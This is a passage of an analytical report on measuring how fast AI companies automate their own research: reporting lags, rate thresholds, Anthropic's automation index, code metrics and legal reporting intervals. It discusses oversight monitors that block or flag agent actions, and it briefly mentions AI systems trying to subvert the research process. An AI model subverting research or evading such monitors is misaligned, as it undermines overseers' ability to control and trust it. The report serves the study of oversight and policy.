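Company reporting added about two months. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15 and came out 30 days later, a short lag for a 186-page document. But Anthropic publishes such reports only about every six months, so if its monitoring had detected the change just after one report, the public might have waited half a year for the next. System cards come out more often, which is why the figures of 1.5 and 1.7 appeared between the August report and METR's assessment.

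Outside review took the remaining twelve weeks. METR started on August 12, two days before the Risk Report came out, so little of that time was spent waiting for access. Its review of the July models came out 16 weeks after their cutoff date, long enough for the horizon to double once at the recent pace. For the last twelve of those weeks, readers of the August report had only the public "not yet", although METR and Anthropic both knew that the private version was less certain.

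Redaction caused little delay, since METR published one week after its fieldwork ended. The main effect was to keep evidence from the public, and that evidence has no publication date. Outsiders got the conclusion after thirteen months but still cannot check most of the reasons for it.

A faster acceleration would show up after fewer models, but reports and reviews would take about as long. If capability doubled every two months, a 5-fold gain would go unreported during the 4.7 months they took here. If it doubled every month, the gain would be 26-fold.

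The thirteen months may also overstate how late the warning about automation was. If other factors began the acceleration and AI took over later, the AI-driven part, which matters most to the policy, started more recently. If it started with Mythos Preview in April, for example, METR's assessment came seven months, or 1.9 doublings, after that. The public data can't show when it started, and the redacted data may not either.

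### Why a threshold on a rate is met late

A doubling in the rate of progress can be confirmed only after the extra progress has happened. If Anthropic also applied its standard of three model generations to the new rate, at one generation every two months, it would confirm the doubling after six months. By then it would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote a criterion that would apply even later into its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. One way for a model to reach the "critical" level of AI self-improvement is to produce an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator. If several months means three, the company would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024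 rate before the criterion applied. OpenAI pairs it with a leading indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, which a single model could meet on the day it finishes training. The framework's lower, "high" level also requires no sustained rate. It depends on whether a model is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Shortening the required stretch would cause more false alarms. A rule that reacted to a single model would have signalled an acceleration with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Opus 4.7 would have cast doubt on it soon afterwards. Similarly, in Ho and colleagues' simulations, a quick method found an acceleration in 38% of steady series.

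Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording lets a company avoid the wait by forecasting the scores of models still in training. METR saw such forecasts at Anthropic, but the public did not. Forecasts can also be wrong, as people at METR found this year. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

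The threshold's position also affects how long it takes to establish a crossing. When the true ratio is close to two, more data narrows the interval around two without showing whether the ratio is above or below it, so it can remain unclear for a long time whether the company has crossed. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements. One candidate would be 1.5, which is the lower end of METR's main interval, so the data that leave a twofold speed-up in doubt would nearly have established a 1.5-fold one.

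## Reporting by AI companies on their own automation

An AI company learns how far it has automated its research before anyone outside does. Its software logs each code change, each instruction employees give AI agents, and each job that runs on its chips. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic gathering and interpreting internal evidence, but a company that tracked the same things continuously could publish a figure within days. The reporting delay therefore depends mostly on when a company chooses to publish, and the first figures that looked like regular reporting appeared only in 2026.

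### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, describes how the company measures AI's share of its R&D, its oversight of AI agents, and how it divides computing power between kinds of work.

Anthropic calls the first measure its R&D Automation Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D", 2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the rating.

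Epoch AI's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The August figure was about a month old when Anthropic published it, and the July task list about two months old. It is less clear how often Anthropic will update the figures, because it presented them as a snapshot, which doesn't commit it to another release date. A monthly figure looks feasible, since a model does the rating and the records accumulate anyway.

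Sampling error would not be an obstacle either. Even if only the 378 finest categories counted as independent observations, with equal weight, the standard error of a 26% share would be about 2.3 percentage points, about one-eleventh of the rise from February.

The oversight and compute measurements also come from recent logs. For oversight, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August. According to IT之家, a monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The compute figures cover July 13 to 20 and were 59 days old on publication. Because they cover only one week, a large training run that started or ended then would change the proportions.

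### Claude as the judge of its own share

Claude does the work and also rates it, so a systematic error in its judgment would affect the whole index. It might count a task as AI-led when a person made the important decisions, perhaps in a conversation that left no record.

The boundary between collaborating and leading matters most. If AI at least collaborated on 90% of the work and led 26%, then it collaborated without leading on 64%. A slightly more generous judge that rated one in five of those tasks as led by AI would raise the index to 39%, even if no one worked differently. Anthropic could accidentally cause such a shift by replacing the judge with a newer Claude model. It could avoid this by having the new judge re-rate the old tasks.

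The share of tasks led by AI can also rise because the mix of tasks changes. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had shipped more than 800 fixes in April that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done it by hand. Suppose Claude leads 10 of a company's 100 tasks, and the company adds 20 new tasks like this, all led by Claude. Claude's share rises from 10% to 25%, although people still do all their earlier work.

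These errors could make the true August figure considerably lower than 26%, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of at least 26-fold in six months. People could resolve much of this uncertainty by independently rating a few hundred of the same tasks and publishing how often they agreed with Claude.

### Two readings and a curve

How often such an index would have to appear depends on how fast the share rises. Because a share cannot pass 100%, it is natural to assume that it follows the same S-shaped curve as benchmark scores, on which ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by the same amount each month. This quantity rose from −4.60 at a share of 1% to −1.05 at 26% six months later, in August, or by 0.59 a month. At that rate, the share would reach 90%, where the quantity is 2.20, about five and a half months after August, around the end of January 2027.

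This calculation is not a forecast. A curve with two adjustable constants passes through any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The result also depends on rough figures. If February's share was 0.5% instead of 1%, the curve reaches 90% after 4.6 months. If Claude's ratings showed twice the true share in August but not in February, the curve takes nine months to reach 90%. The tasks left to people may also be the hardest to automate, in which case the share would level off.

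OpenAI's own plans suggest slower progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, fourteen months after the curve passes 90%. The two milestones differ, since AI could lead most of a company's tasks well before the company had a system that deserved to be called a researcher.

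On the curve, a half-yearly index would give no reading between 26% and 90%. Its next reading, for February 2027, would be 92% and, with the same lag, would be published in mid-March. A quarterly index would give one reading in between, 67% for November, and a monthly index would give five.

The missing readings would matter because the possible speedup rises steeply as the share of work Claude leads approaches 100%. If Claude finished that share, p, instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is 1.35 times at 26%, about 3 times at 67% and about 13 times at 92%. Actual gains would be smaller, since people still have to supervise and experiments still need chips, but the upper limit would rise almost tenfold between one half-yearly index reading and the next.

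### Lines of code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before the company introduced Claude Code in February 2025. A higher figure, over 90%, circulated at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* attributes it to an estimate by Anthropic's leadership that also counts scripts and experimental code.

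Like a nearly saturated benchmark, the share of code written by models can show little further progress, because it is already 80% and cannot exceed 100%. The amount of code per person has no such limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa puts the multiple at 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, so the amount doubled about every 3.6 months between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

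Anthropic warned that eightfold is almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa's July note, mentioned earlier, tries to work out how large the true gain could be. It treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, reading results and writing:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

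Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values colleagues found reasonable. If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

Extra code may be of little use without more of the other research work, so Kwa varies how easily one can replace the other. Over a wide middle range, estimated output still grows between 2.75-fold and 2.91-fold. If the two complement each other strongly, researchers spend less of their time on code, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI has made coding about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same increase. Assuming that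 AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code lowers the estimate to between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold.

Three other possibilities could bring the gain below two. The first is that AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for their tasks, though the interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. With that correction, Anthropic's eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold, and researchers' output grows only 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold. But wordiness probably doesn't explain the most recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when the line count was 2.5 times its old level.

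The second is code of little value, such as a tool that maps a project's tasks, which people produce because doing so now takes almost no effort. The third is that researchers may spend more time on code than is good for their research, because working with agents is fun. Kwa considers all three plausible but thinks they would have to be very large, and settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

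Others at METR disagree with both the note's assumptions and its conclusion, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The weakest assumption seems to be that people divide their time sensibly, since developers in METR's trial badly misjudged whether AI was helping them. Even so, the note led to a useful early estimate. Kwa takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli also uses, in which labor counts for 55% of research progress and compute for the rest. With this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up progress about 1.8-fold, and a 2.5-fold gain about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's private estimate for July was just below two. An outsider came close to it four months before METR's assessment, using one public figure and some strong assumptions, although the same method would have given only 1.4 with wordier code.

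The calculation also shows that two indicators of the same change can grow at very different rates. When code per person doubles every 3.6 months, its square root doubles only about every seven months. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own data, which show researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

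### Tests that need no new survey

Companies also run some tests on every model, so getting a new result takes little extra work. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the training code for a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up doubled about every 2.7 months, but it comes from one kind of task with a goal that a computer can check.

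Another test concerns judgment, which METR has found hard to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when an employee had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's suggestion or the employee's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 cases each, the difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The test favors the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it includes only moments when the employee's choice had gone wrong.

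Pretraining loss, the newest kind of company data, becomes available earlier than any of these. It is the L in the scaling law above and measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. A company knows it when pretraining ends, before its employees can use the finished model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve going back to GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's on December 4.

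Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it would miss any acceleration from that stage. It also depends on the test text, so the two companies' curves are comparable only if both used the same text.

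### Proposals for regular reporting

In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that evidence on automated AI R&D depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Companies have since published more, including Anthropic's figures in June, two sets of figures in September and the two loss curves. These releases are still voluntary, and only the two loss curves measure the same thing. CSET recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. It also doubts that even good indicators could detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, which agrees with Ord's conclusion about local measurements.

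The most detailed list of candidates is that of Chan and colleagues, who propose fourteen metrics and sort them by how hard they are to collect. For the extent of automation, the relatively easy ones are:

- the number of AI researchers and how their performance varies;
- how a company divides its compute among activities;
- the capital share, meaning compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI R&D.

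Payroll, scheduling and accounting systems already hold most of these data. If AI replaces human work, headcount might fall, more compute might go to running models inside the company, and the capital share might rise. Each can also change for other reasons. A company that buys chips for a bigger training run will show a higher capital share even if it automates no more than before, and a company that automates quickly may still be hiring. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together.

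A record of how researchers spend their time would also show automation fairly directly, but keeping one takes more effort and raises privacy problems. For oversight, the easiest metrics to collect are surveys on the use of AI in important decisions, researchers' time, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. Counting cases in which an AI system tried to subvert the research process is harder, and checking how many faults in AI-written work went undetected is the hardest.

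Such lists could also give early warning. A company has to change an agent's permissions before the agent can use them, so if a new list allowed agents to start large training runs without approval, readers could learn of the change before it had any effect on the pace of progress. Readers can't calculate a doubling time from a list, but they also don't need a series of measurements for it to be useful.

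Embedded evaluators could check Claude's ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks. Under the plan that Anthropic announced with its index, these evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the index.

### The intervals the law sets

California and the European Union already require some reports at fixed intervals. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the office about. They must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent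 danger to life.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. When signatories put a model that poses systemic risk on the market, they give the AI Office a report on it. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is due within a month. They assess their safety and security frameworks at least every twelve months.

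The table shows how much a quantity grows between one report and the next. It leaves out the time a company takes to prepare a report.

| Doubling time | 3 months (SB 53, internal use) | 6 months (EU code, model reports) | 12 months (both, frameworks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
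| 1 month | 8-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Quarterly summaries are frequent enough at today's pace of AI progress, and they cover models that a company has not released, which few public indicators do. But the summaries go to a state office, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Neither text requires a company to report what share of its research AI performs. A developer could meet every deadline without disclosing that this share had risen from 25% to 90%, unless its own risk assessment covered the change.

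### Secrecy, gaming and unchecked numbers

Companies mainly object that the data would help competitors, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment. This objection is stronger for a list of research bottlenecks, which would show a rival where to look for improvements, than for a single percentage such as the automation index, which reveals little about how a company achieved it. Anthropic has already published its automation index and compute shares.

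For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies poorly in a small industry. If there were only two companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Totals would also obscure a speedup at a single company, which readers most need to see. If one of three equal companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the total would rise by only a third.

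The second objection is that companies may manipulate a number that has consequences for them. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for lines of code, but a company could still raise or lower the count by changing its coding style. It may want to report high automation to impress investors and recruits, or low automation to stay further from a threshold in its own safety policy. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results voluntarily and to omit weak ones or report them selectively. A fixed reporting schedule would help because omissions would be easy to notice.

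Haste can also introduce errors. The introduction to Anthropic's June post measures the eightfold increase in code against 2021 to 2025, while the body measures it against 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose, so an eightfold increase over the 2021 to 2025 baseline would be a larger gain. Kwa used 2021 to 2024, which fits the chart, rather than the introduction's incorrect baseline.

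Requiring a full outside check before publication would prevent such mistakes but make publication much slower. METR's assessment took about twelve weeks from the start of its work to publication. Added to the index's one-month lag, a check of that length would make the data nearly four months old when published. A quantity that doubles every two months grows 3.7-fold in that time, compared with 1.4-fold in one month.

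Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of economic growth and revise it later. An AI company could do the same with estimates of its own automation, with embedded evaluators checking each estimate after it appears and publishing a correction. On a quarterly schedule, a twelve-week check would finish about a week before the next estimate came out.
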